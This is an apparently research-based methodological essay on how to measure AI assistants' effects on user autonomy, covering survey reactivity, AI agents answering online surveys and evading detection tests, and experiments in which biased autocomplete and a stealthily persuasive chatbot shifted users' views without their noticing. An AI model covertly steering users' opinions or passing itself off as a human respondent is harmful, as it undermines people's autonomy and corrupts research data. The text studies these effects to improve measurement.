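Answering a question can make people reflect. A participant asked to rate how many of the reasons for her plan were her own may notice that none were, and work out her own next time. Her autonomy may really have risen, but ordinary users, who aren't asked such questions, would not get this benefit.

Asking a question mid-conversation can also weaken the influence being measured. If rating scales appear just after the assistant has recommended a job, the pause gives the user time to doubt the recommendation. The assistant may then seem less persuasive than it is in an uninterrupted conversation.

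Participants also guess what the researchers hope to find and may answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Everyone in the trial knows whether they have the assistant, and a title such as "AI and your autonomy" would reveal what the study is about. Some might report feeling free to please the researchers, while others might overstate their independence because relying on a chatbot embarrasses them. A neutral title and questions on other topics help to hide the hypothesis. To estimate the remaining demand effect, researchers could run a pilot in which they tell half the participants that some experts expect assistants to increase autonomy, and the other half that some expect assistants to reduce it. If the two halves' ratings differ by 0.3 points, a difference of 0.2 points in the trial is weak evidence that the assistant affected autonomy.

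People who know that researchers will read their chats may leave out private facts that matter to a decision, such as a debt or a quarrel. The assistant then has less to work with, so the trial could understate both its benefits and its harms. Search queries usually reveal less, so recording probably changes behavior less in the search group. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, told 250 survey participants that the survey would record their typing and clicks, and some still pasted in answers that seemed to come from a chatbot. Recording does not deter everyone, but without an unrecorded group we cannot tell how many people it deterred. The trial could save full chats for a random half of participants and only the number and length of sessions for the rest. Researchers would tell everyone truthfully what they save, then compare the two groups' final scores.

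### How large the effect is

Health researchers have run many experiments on the question-behaviour effect, in which asking people about a behaviour changes it. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials, which had about 104,000 participants in total. Answering questions shifted later behaviour by an average of 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09).

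Even this small figure may be too high. The six trials with preregistered protocols averaged -0.02 (-0.07 to 0.04), while the other 37 averaged 0.09. Miles and colleagues also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The effect varied widely by behavior. It was 0.03 for drinking alcohol, 0.21 for physical activity and 0.50 for flossing, though the flossing figure is based on only about 160 people.

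In most of these trials, people answered questions about a specific behaviour, whereas autonomy questions require them to examine themselves, often repeatedly. In a more comparable study, *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024) sent 313 students questions by phone three or nine times a day for a week. The students' mood did not change, but their emotional clarity (how sure they were of what they felt) rose by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, about equally in both groups.

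Ottenstein and colleagues infer that the exact number of daily probes matters little, but their experiment did not test whether answering the clarity questions more often makes people clearer about their mood. Both groups answered those questions three times a day, and the six extra probes covered only mood, personality and the situation. Both groups also received probes, so the rise in clarity could have had other causes. The clarity questions asked how easy the students found it to rate their mood and how certain they were of their ratings. Practice at rating could improve those answers without giving the students more insight.

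The same could happen with an item such as "This decision reflects what I really want". The earlier studies that Ottenstein and colleagues review mostly found no reactivity in pain, stress or mood, but a few found increases in alcohol use and in suicidal thoughts or behaviour among teenagers. Ottenstein and colleagues also cite work suggesting that reactivity depends partly on how much the questions make people reflect and on whether people consider the behaviour desirable. Both factors could easily apply to relying on AI.

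### The Solomon four-group design

If questions raise scores equally in both groups, the comparison between the groups is still correct. The more serious problem is an interaction, in which a pre-test changes how people respond to the assistant. The Solomon four-group design detects this by randomly assigning the pre-test as well as the treatment. In the example trial, 100 people would fall into each of four groups, and all of them would complete the questionnaire at the end. Suppose the final averages are as follows:

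| | AI assistant | Web search | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pre-test | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Without a pre-test | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

The interaction is the difference between the two apparent effects:

$$(3.9 - 3.5) - (3.6 - 3.5) = 0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3.$$

Three quarters of the effect in the pre-tested groups is due to sensitisation, the pre-test's influence on how people respond to the assistant or report on it. The search group scored 3.5 with or without the pre-test, so answering questions did not by itself raise the scores.

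The design does not explain the 0.3. People who first answer questions about their values may then ask the assistant for help with those values, and end up more autonomous. They may also have guessed the hypothesis and reported what they thought the researchers wanted. Either way, 0.1 is the better estimate for ordinary users, who take no pre-test. Averaging all four groups would give an effect of 0.25, which is wrong with or without a pre-test.

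The main drawback is the large sample required. If a trial has 400 people and scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about -0.01 to 0.61, and the trial has only about a 47% chance of detecting a true interaction of 0.3. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 900 people. The estimate of 0.1 is also uncertain, with an interval from -0.12 to 0.32.

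Without a pre-test, the trial would need more people. If scores at the start and end correlate at 0.7, adjusting for starting scores roughly halves the number needed. Starting scores also help researchers check whether the questions have kept their meaning. A sensible compromise for a trial of 400 is to give everyone the pre-test several weeks before assignment, in a survey on several topics that does not mention AI. The researchers could then test for sensitisation in a separate, larger study.

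### When to ask

Less frequent questions disturb people less but rely more on their memory. *When All Else Fails, Listen to the Patient* describes a trial in which 24-hour monitoring showed that the drug ramipril lowered patients' blood pressure, while readings in the doctor's office missed the effect. One possible reason is that visiting a doctor raises some people's blood pressure. A single questionnaire at the end of the trial could mislead in similar ways, because it would capture only one moment and the occasion itself could affect the answers.

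| Method | What it disturbs | What it misses or forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Probes during a conversation | The conversation, by giving people time for second thoughts | How people judge the decision later |
| Short questions after each decision | Later decisions, if people start to expect the questions | Doubts and regrets that come later |
| An evening diary | The following days, if looking back makes people reflect | Brief moments of pressure, and days that people skip |
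| A scale at the end of the study | Very little before it | Much of the early weeks, and decisions that were easy to forget |

Frequent questions also burden participants. In the experiment in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden*, people who received more probes a day found the study more burdensome, although they were no less likely to answer.

For the example trial, I would ask three questions after each of the six decisions and use a longer scale at the end. A random quarter of each group would get only the final scale, so researchers could check whether the earlier questions had changed the final scores.

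### What a shorter scale gives up

The Trust in Automation Scale is the 12-item questionnaire from 2000 that Scharowski and colleagues tested. McGrath, Lack and colleagues argue in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) that answering 12 items interrupts people's interaction with an AI and may influence it. Researchers therefore usually give the scale at the end of a task, and so miss how trust grows, breaks and recovers during it. The team cut the scale to three items, covering how confident people feel in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. These items correlated most strongly with the total score and with people's intention to use the AI.

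In two experiments with 362 people, an untrustworthy assistant scored lower on both versions. But participants only read a story about the assistant and did not interact with it, so the experiments could not show whether answering three items interrupts an interaction less.

The short scale also has no item about integrity and no negatively worded item. McGrath and colleagues stress that it still detected an assistant that lacked integrity. However, participants learned from the study's story that the assistant had listed sponsored phone plans first and that they had overpaid. Real users might never learn about the sponsorship.

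The three items had an internal consistency of 0.97, which implies that they correlate at about 0.92, so the second and third questions add little to the first. Choosing autonomy items in the same way would favour three near-synonyms for free choice and drop the items about pressure, which correlate less with the rest.

Items that cover different parts of autonomy would be better. The first could ask whether the participant felt free to choose, the second whether the plan fits what she wants, and the third whether she felt pushed towards an option. If the items correlate at 0.4 after the third is reverse-scored, their average has a reliability of only about 0.67 for one decision, but averaging over six decisions would raise the reliability.

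### When an AI answers the questionnaire

Participants in online studies may have an AI answer for them. The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent could complete surveys while keeping up a consistent human persona. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) adds that such agents can infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that confirm it, which would be a demand effect even though no human answered.

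Estimates of how often AI answers survey questions depend on what researchers count. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get AI help with some answers from agents that complete whole surveys, and argue that Westwood's warning confuses the two. Xu and Malkin looked for AI help with written answers by checking for signs of copying and pasting and by asking people directly. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, counted anyone who failed at least one of five tests, including tests for unusual typing and for obeying instructions in invisible text. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports on an automated check for agents among 5,200 respondents.

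| Study | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin (data from 2025) | Suspected AI help with written answers | 8% | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | At least one failed AI test | 6% | 41% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Suspected AI agents or other bots | 1% or less | 11–16% |

The results for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, are compatible if agents are rare there and a few people get help with their writing. When Zhang and colleagues tested 211 people in person, 2.4% also failed, so some of the 6% are probably false alarms. The lowest figure comes from a Prolific-funded study that used Prolific's own detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool classified all 249 test surveys correctly, but Westwood objects that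 outsiders cannot check it.

Detection works well against careless users but poorly against determined ones. Zhang and colleagues caught every agent that worked without human help and whose designer had not seen their tests. A designer who knew the tests built an agent they never caught. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues consider it too expensive to be a threat. But an eight-week trial might pay enough to make such an agent worthwhile.

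Detecting AI use from the text of answers is harder still. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) used AI agents to imitate real respondents to three surveys from before 2020. Given one human and one imitation, the best existing text detectors would pick out the imitation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A detector based on the length, number and relevance of each respondent's answers reached 75%. When set to flag no more than 5% of humans, it caught 28% of the imitations. If 6% of responses came from AI, about three quarters of the flagged responses would be human. The method also needs several written answers per person, but most autonomy questionnaires contain only rating scales.

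### Comparing heavy and light users

AI-written answers are especially harmful when a study compares heavy and light AI users, because heavy users are probably more likely to submit them. Suppose people in both groups have the same true average $m$, AI-written answers average $a$, and the shares of AI-written answers are $p_H$ among heavy users and $p_L$ among light users. The expected difference between the groups is then

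$$(p_H - p_L)(a - m).$$

Suppose AI writes the answers for 12% of heavy users and 2% of the comparison group, and AI-written answers average 4.5 while people's own average 3.7. Heavy users would then appear more autonomous by $0.10 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ points. With 1,000 people per group and a standard deviation of 0.8, a study would have about a 61% chance of finding this false difference statistically significant.

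We don't know how AI-written answers would differ on an autonomy scale. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users answered six of nine opinion questions differently from everyone else. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the others came from Prolific, so the differences may reflect the platforms more than AI use. The suspected users also did worse on a reading question that leading chatbots answered correctly, which suggests that some of them carelessly answered the multiple-choice questions themselves.

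Removing suspicious responses can create a new bias. In Zhang and colleagues' study, respondents who failed the tests rated using AI in surveys as more ethical (2.47 against 1.04). Removing them lowered the Mechanical Turk average from 2.33 to 1.22, close to the average for people tested in person. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that AI answers distort results. But people who use AI to fill in surveys may sincerely see less wrong with it, in which case removing them discards a real opinion. If the heavy users who have AI fill in their questionnaires are also the least autonomous, removing them makes heavy use look better for autonomy than it is.

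Preventing the problem is therefore better than removing people later, but some methods backfire. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave low-quality answers, and at least 27.5% still seemed to use AI. Asking people not to use AI may work better on Prolific. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use by none of the 50 people they had asked there and by four of the 50 they had not, though a difference that small could be chance. Checks can also change how people answer. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites evidence that attention checks make people deliberate more, as well as research that found no effect on scale answers. Placing these checks after the autonomy items is safest.

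In the example trial, the assistant group could use the chatbot to answer the questionnaires. Researchers should ask both groups to answer without help, apply the same checks to both, and report the results with and without suspicious responses. They could also have a randomly chosen part of each group complete the final questionnaire under supervision. If the assistant's apparent effect is much smaller under supervision than at home, possible reasons include AI-written answers at home and the supervisor's presence.

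## Dealing with influence that users do not notice

People can answer every question themselves, carefully and honestly, and still be wrong about their own autonomy. If an assistant talked the woman from the first section into distrusting her partner, she would sincerely call the decision to wait her own. Better-worded questions would not change her answer, because she does not know that anything influenced her. Her autonomy score might even rise if the assistant made her more sure of herself.

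### What people can report about their own judgements

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

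In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide. When asked directly, about a third said the pairs had probably affected them.

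These reports were not very informative either. For each expected answer, Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many students the pairs had really influenced, using students who had not seen the relevant pair as a comparison. They then divided the number of students who reported an influence by this estimate. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244%, and at 244%, at least 59% of the reports must have been false. In another study, students watched a film while a power saw ran outside, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, though it had no detectable effect. Asking users whether an assistant influenced them can therefore produce false alarms as well as misses.

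Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer questions about what influenced them by applying everyday theories about what usually influences a judgement. People's reports are therefore right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, as an assistant's open recommendation is. The order in which the assistant lists the options, or its omission of an argument, is neither noticeable nor plausible as a cause.

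More recent evidence is more favourable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and could earn a bonus for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did, so people were not just inferring their weights from their own behaviour.

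The task made introspection easier, since the attributes were in plain view and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose. More importantly, people can know how much weight they give each attribute without knowing where those weights came from. A participant in the example trial might correctly report that salary mattered most when she compared two jobs, but be unaware that it matters so much to her now because the assistant put it first in every comparison for eight weeks.

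*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection confuse a mental process with its causes, so the stocking study does not show that people misperceive their own decision-making. Even if that is right, a researcher studying autonomy still needs to know what caused the decision.

### Defending a choice one did not make

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. Johansson's team had begun to do so in 2005 with an experiment on what they called choice blindness. Participants chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped some of the choices before asking for reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants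 noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made.

Wu tried the method with AI-written text, asking 50 people on Prolific to compare pairs of responses and explain their preferences. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant praised the swapped response for its "specific and accurate" information, although it contained factual errors.

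People probably had weak preferences in this task. They agreed with the existing ratings of the same responses only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Wu notes that people detect more of the manipulated answers, between a third and a half, when the answers concern moral and political attitudes. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, since nine who had reported no swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu considers this unimportant for training AI systems, because the recorded answer is the same either way. It matters for autonomy, though, because someone who notices the swap and lets it pass still knows what she chose.

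AI assistants could cause a similar error by accident, because they often restate what a user wants. If an assistant summarises a man's priorities as "career first" when he had put his family first, he might accept the summary and explain why his career matters. His actual preference could then change. Wu cites experiments in which secretly reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote.

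### Two experiments with biased autocomplete

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). In two preregistered experiments, 2,582 participants wrote short essays while a language model suggested how to continue. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure.

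In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about whether schools should use standardised tests. One group wrote without help. A second group saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which was instructed to favour testing, and could press tab to accept them. A third group saw no suggestions but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Afterwards, everyone answered a question about testing on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), hidden among questions on unrelated topics. The autocomplete group's answers were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group's. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

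The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. These users chose to refuse the suggestions, so comparing them with the whole control group is not a randomised comparison. But the resulting bias probably makes the shift look smaller than it was. In an earlier related study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people accepted fewer suggestions when the model probably disagreed with them. If the same was true here, those who refused started further from the AI's position than average.

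The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each of them wrote about the death penalty, voting by people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. The opinions of people who used the AI moved towards the position it suggested, while those of the control group did not change. The researchers warned some users about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift.

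The team measured awareness by asking users what they thought of the assistant. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

Some of the people who denied being influenced may have been right. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the users moved by one point and the rest didn't move, in which case many of the denials were true. Agreement that suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" is also hard to interpret, because a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced. The 2023 study used very similar questions, but only people who had worked with a biased model answered them, so we do not know how many would have called an unbiased model balanced. The study did find that 30% of people noticed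 the imbalance in the model's suggestions when it opposed their views, but only 10% did when it shared them.

### When warnings work

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which a chatbot tried to change people's minds about a political question. Some participants first read a short notice explaining that language models can follow instructions to persuade and may emphasise one side. Unlike the failed warnings, this notice reduced the change in attitudes, by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

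The reduction is clear, but its size depends on how one averages the results. Averaged in points instead of percentages, it was 2.06 points on a 100-point scale, only about a quarter of the average 8.42-point change among people who read no warning.

The contrast may arise because a chatbot's arguments are not the user's own, so she can discount them once warned. Autocomplete puts the argument into her own essay, where it is harder to separate from what she meant to write. Williams-Ceci suspects that warnings may have to appear alongside the biased suggestions to work. Nobody has compared the two settings with the same topic, model and warning, so either explanation could be wrong.

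### Why comparing groups finds what people miss

The participants in these experiments did not have to recognise any influence. They only had to say what they thought about standardised tests, which people can do much better than they can explain why they think it. Let $Y_i(1)$ be the opinion that person $i$ would hold after using a biased assistant, and $Y_i(0)$ the opinion she would hold without it. The influence on her is

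$$Y_i(1) - Y_i(0).$$

To report the AI's influence on her opinion, a user would need to know $Y_i(0)$, the opinion she would have held without the AI. Researchers cannot observe it either. But if they randomly assign people to use the AI or not, the control group's average opinion estimates what the users' average would have been without it, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the average influence.

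To detect influence from average opinions, researchers must know which way the assistant pushes each user. Suppose 100 users lean towards moving house and 100 towards staying, and the assistant encourages whatever each user already prefers. If every user's opinion shifts half a point further in its original direction, the average doesn't change. Researchers would need to record which way each user leaned at the start and measure how far their opinion later shifted in that direction.

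Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, scored attitudes in this way. They gave 3,160 registered voters a general-purpose chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% confidence interval -0.000 to 0.069). A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 0.36 standard deviations.

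The example trial is too small to detect such effects reliably. With 200 people per group, it would have about a 6% chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with a 5% chance of finding a shift when there is none. Even if accounting for starting attitudes improved its precision as much as it seems to have done for Velez and colleagues, the chance of detection would be only about 12%.

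The low figure is reassuring about politics, which people rarely discuss with chatbots. Four in ten users of the persuasive version never saw a mention of basic income, despite efforts to bring it up. The figure is less reassuring about personal decisions, because a participant in the example trial who is wondering whether to change jobs will raise the subject herself, perhaps every week.

Velez and colleagues also provide the comparison that the autocomplete studies lacked. Users of the persuasive version rated it as more biased than the control group rated theirs, but only by 0.12 standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly normal, a randomly chosen user of the persuasive version would give a higher bias rating than a randomly chosen control user about 53% of the time. Users noticed something as a group, but one person's rating is almost useless for telling which version that person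 used. Noticing also did not make people immune, since those who had the open argument could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and their views changed the most.

### When a change of mind is a loss of autonomy

People often change their minds for good reasons. If a suggestion convinced someone with an argument about school tests that she had not considered, her new opinion may be as much her own as one she formed by reading a newspaper. A shift towards the assistant's position therefore does not by itself show that she lost autonomy.

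The group that read the list of arguments helps with this objection. If $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average opinion,

$$\bar{Y}_{\text{auto}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{list}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}) + (\bar{Y}_{\text{auto}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{list}}).$$

The first difference on the right is the effect of reading the arguments, and the second is the extra effect of receiving them as autocomplete. Suppose the averages were 2.9 without help, 3.1 with the list and 3.4 with autocomplete. Reading the arguments would then account for 0.2 of the 0.5-point shift, and receiving them as autocomplete for the other 0.3. The actual experiment also found an extra effect, and an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence.

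The extra effect may have a rational cause, though. People who used autocomplete may have paid more attention to the same reasons, since people can skim a list, while autocomplete shows them an argument just when they are looking for one. Writing also makes people think, and thinking harder about an argument is a legitimate way to be convinced by it. To separate attention from other causes, researchers could ask the list group to use the arguments in their essays and then test how well both groups understood them.

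The effect of the list could be harmful, because it contained only arguments for testing. Someone could reason well from it and still reach a conclusion she would have rejected had she seen the arguments against it. Adding a group that sees arguments from both sides would show how much of the shift depends on what the AI left out.

Researchers can also vary features of the AI that give users no reason to change their views. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), people read AI search answers that favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The slant of the answers strongly affected their attitudes, and the flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Being flattered is no reason to prefer one voting system to another, so the change due to flattery is harder to defend as learning.

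Questions with a correct answer avoid the objection more simply. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with the help of an AI that made systematic mistakes, and then classified more samples alone. People who keep making the AI's mistakes without it cannot say that it taught them something true. Warning participants about AI error reduced this carry-over. Personal decisions seldom have correct answers, but they often depend on facts that can be checked, such as the cost of moving house. The example trial could test whether participants got those facts right.

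### What committed users say about their own agency

Long interviews are an alternative to questionnaires for finding out how AI affects people. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in New York, Singapore and Berlin between April and July 2025. The main participants used AI chatbots every day. They recorded short videos about three notable experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work, often showing the researchers recent conversations. In each city, four of them also gave a joint interview with a friend or relative, and four gave a follow-up interview online.

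Participants most often said that using AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. Beacock and colleagues sort these perceived gains into five dimensions.

| Dimension | Ability that people felt they had gained | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Completing tasks | Identifying an unfamiliar part of a broken door from a photo |
| Cognitive | Thinking clearly and forming opinions | Structuring one's thoughts in philosophical conversations |
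| Affective | Understanding and managing emotions | Calming down enough to judge a situation |
| Relational | Getting on with other people | Preparing for an interview by comparing personality profiles |
| Structural | Dealing with institutions | Learning enough about autism services to question a son's clinicians |

Perceived agency in this sense means feeling capable of acting on the world. It is closer to what self-determination theory calls competence than to what it calls autonomy, and it is broader than the sense of having caused a particular event. Someone could gain in all five dimensions while pursuing goals the chatbot had given her.

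Angela, an American with several jobs and little support from family or friends, described some of the largest gains. She credited a chatbot with helping her leave her partner, get an abusive manager fired and reverse her prediabetes. Her account may be true, and she may have wanted to leave her partner, but it would sound much the same if the chatbot had talked her into leaving. Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives tended to report the largest gains and to use AI for more sensitive matters, so the most enthusiastic reports may come from the people an assistant could influence most.

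Many participants felt more capable but still worried about the future. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and feared that he was "getting dumb". Others worried about becoming addicted or unable to improve by themselves. Few felt more able to influence larger forces such as the labour market or AI itself. Beacock and colleagues caution that some of the perceived gains may be illusory or may consist of greater confidence without new skills or material benefits, and that short-term gains could reduce long-term ability.

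The participants used chatbots every day, so the study probably left out people who had tried one and felt worse off. This particularly weakens the claim that people keep using AI because the gains they perceive outweigh its errors, since anyone who gave up after a serious error was missing from the study. In the follow-up interviews, the researchers also asked participants to respond to the study's initial hypotheses, which may have encouraged agreement.

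Google, which sells AI chatbots, funded the research, and four of the nine authors work there. The paper's warnings about illusory gains do not read like advertising, but a study that Google did not fund would be useful. Interviews like these are a good source of hypotheses and questionnaire wording, but they cannot show that users became more autonomous. Even users' approval of particular conversations is a poor guide to their autonomy (see the section on conversation records).

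### Ordinary errors need other remedies

The usual remedies for self-report bias do not work for unnoticed influence, though researchers sometimes treat it as one more form of that bias. Those remedies help people give the answer they already have in mind, and a user who has not noticed an influence has the wrong answer in mind.

| Source of error | Example in the trial | What helps |
|---|---|---|
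| Social desirability, or giving answers that look good | A participant hides that she copied the assistant's plan | Private answers and neutral wording |
| Agreement bias | She agrees that she chose freely and also that she felt pushed | Items worded in both directions |
| Faulty recall | She misremembers what she wanted eight weeks ago | Asking at the time and keeping the answers |
| Shared-method correlation | Her good mood raises both her autonomy score and her rating of the assistant | Measuring one of them on another day or from records of behaviour |
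| Unnoticed influence | She sincerely takes the assistant's idea for her own | Random assignment to assistants that lean different ways |

Using the same method to measure two things can make them correlate even when neither affects the other. Suppose mood accounts for 20% of the variance in both people's autonomy scores and their ratings of the assistant, and nothing else connects the two. The scores and ratings will still correlate at 0.20. In a study with 400 people, this correlation would be statistically significant about 98% of the time, and the researchers might conclude that better assistants make people more autonomous.

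People may also appear unaware of an influence when they are only unwilling to admit it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to seem foolish, and users may be just as reluctant to say that a chatbot changed their minds. Researchers can check for this by telling participants, at the very end, that different versions of the assistant leaned towards different options, and offering a bonus for guessing which one they had. If people had noticed the lean but were too embarrassed to mention it, most should now guess correctly. With 200 people and two versions, guessing at random would produce between 43% and 57% correct answers in 95 out of 100 such studies.

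Agreement bias is a less likely explanation of the autocomplete results. People who agree with everything would look unaware on one question, by saying that the suggestions were balanced, and aware on the other, by saying that the assistant had changed their thinking. Most participants gave the unaware answer to both questions.

Faulty recall can hide an influence from the person it affected. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people wrote essays against their own views and changed their attitudes as a result. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said their views had been the same. In the 2023 autocomplete study, researchers asked people at the end what they had thought of social media before the task. The biased models had shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. A retrospective pre-test would therefore miss part of the change that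 a record of the original answer would capture.

### Revealing the influence and asking again

Unnoticed influence does not always undermine autonomy. People pick up tastes and values from parents and friends without noticing, and many would be happy to learn where these came from. On one view, autonomy depends on whether a person would still endorse her motive if she reflected on it and knew how she had acquired it. If the woman who distrusts her partner read a fair account of how the assistant had argued and still thought the assistant was right about him, her decision to wait would be her own.

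Researchers can turn this idea into a debriefing test. They record people's opinions, let them use an assistant with a known slant, and ask for their opinions again. They then explain the slant, show each person where it appeared in her conversation, and supply the arguments that the assistant left out. After a day or two, they ask whether she still holds the opinion and, separately, whether she accepts the way she came to hold it. The answers can differ because she might resent the manipulation but have found better reasons for the same view.

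Reading the arguments that the slanted assistant left out could change anyone's opinion, so the test also needs people who used a balanced assistant and then read the same arguments. Suppose that without debriefing, opinion ratings average 3.5 among users of the slanted assistant and 3.0 among users of the balanced one. With debriefing, the averages are 3.2 and 2.9. The difference has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3 points, so 60% of the influence remains. Detecting such a change takes a large sample. If opinions have a standard deviation of 1 point, a study that splits 400 people equally between the four conditions would have only about a 24% chance of detecting that debriefing had removed half of the influence.

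The second autocomplete experiment included a simple form of this test, in which some users learned of the bias right after writing. Their attitudes had still shifted as much as everyone else's. These users may have considered the new information and endorsed their new opinions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, takes the more worrying view that "nothing helped", as quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Attitude ratings alone cannot distinguish between these interpretations, because a person who agrees with her new opinion on reflection gives the same rating as a person who cannot undo the influence.

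Choice blindness is a reason not to take endorsement at face value. Wu's participants readily justified responses they had rejected minutes earlier, so a user may just as readily justify an opinion she got from an assistant. Faulty recall makes this worse, because a user who believes she always held the opinion will assume that the debriefing is about other people. Seeing her original answer should help, although she may explain it away.

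Debriefing can also make people overcorrect. Some will abandon a sensible opinion because they dislike having been manipulated, or because they think the researchers expect them to. And after eight weeks, the assistant may have changed the values a person uses to judge its influence, so even careful reflection may not be neutral.

The test works best when the researchers created the slant and can describe it exactly. They could show a participant that an ordinary commercial assistant recommended changing jobs in nine of her ten conversations, but they would not know whether that was bias or good advice. However, if they slanted the advice in the example trial and debriefing did not undo the influence, a participant could leave her job or her partner because of the experiment. Researchers should therefore limit slanted assistants to choices with little at stake, such as how to spend a small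 bonus, even though the results may not carry over to bigger decisions.

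## Measuring autonomy by what people choose and do

Participants may not notice an assistant's influence, but it may still show in what they do. Behavioural measures record whether a participant accepts the assistant's plan or changes it, keeps a decision or hands it over, and carries on or gives up when the assistant is removed. These measures do not depend on participants' insight into their own minds. But each action could have several motives, only some of them autonomous.

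### What people do when nobody requires anything

The oldest behavioural measure comes from the research that led to self-determination theory. In 1971, Edward Deci gave students puzzles to solve, then left the room for eight minutes, telling them they could do as they liked. They had magazines within reach. Deci measured how long each student kept working on the puzzles during this free-choice period. Students he had paid for solving puzzles tended to spend less free time on them once the payments stopped.

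Nikolova and colleagues used a similar measure in a 2026 experiment, which Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* summarises. They asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to rate the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. They told half the participants that a marketing professional had written the slogans and the other half that AI software had. At the end, participants could propose their own slogan. About 26% did, and the share was 3.4 percentage points lower in the group with the AI label. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 points. The example trial, with 200 people per group, would have only about a 12% chance of detecting a 3.4-point difference.

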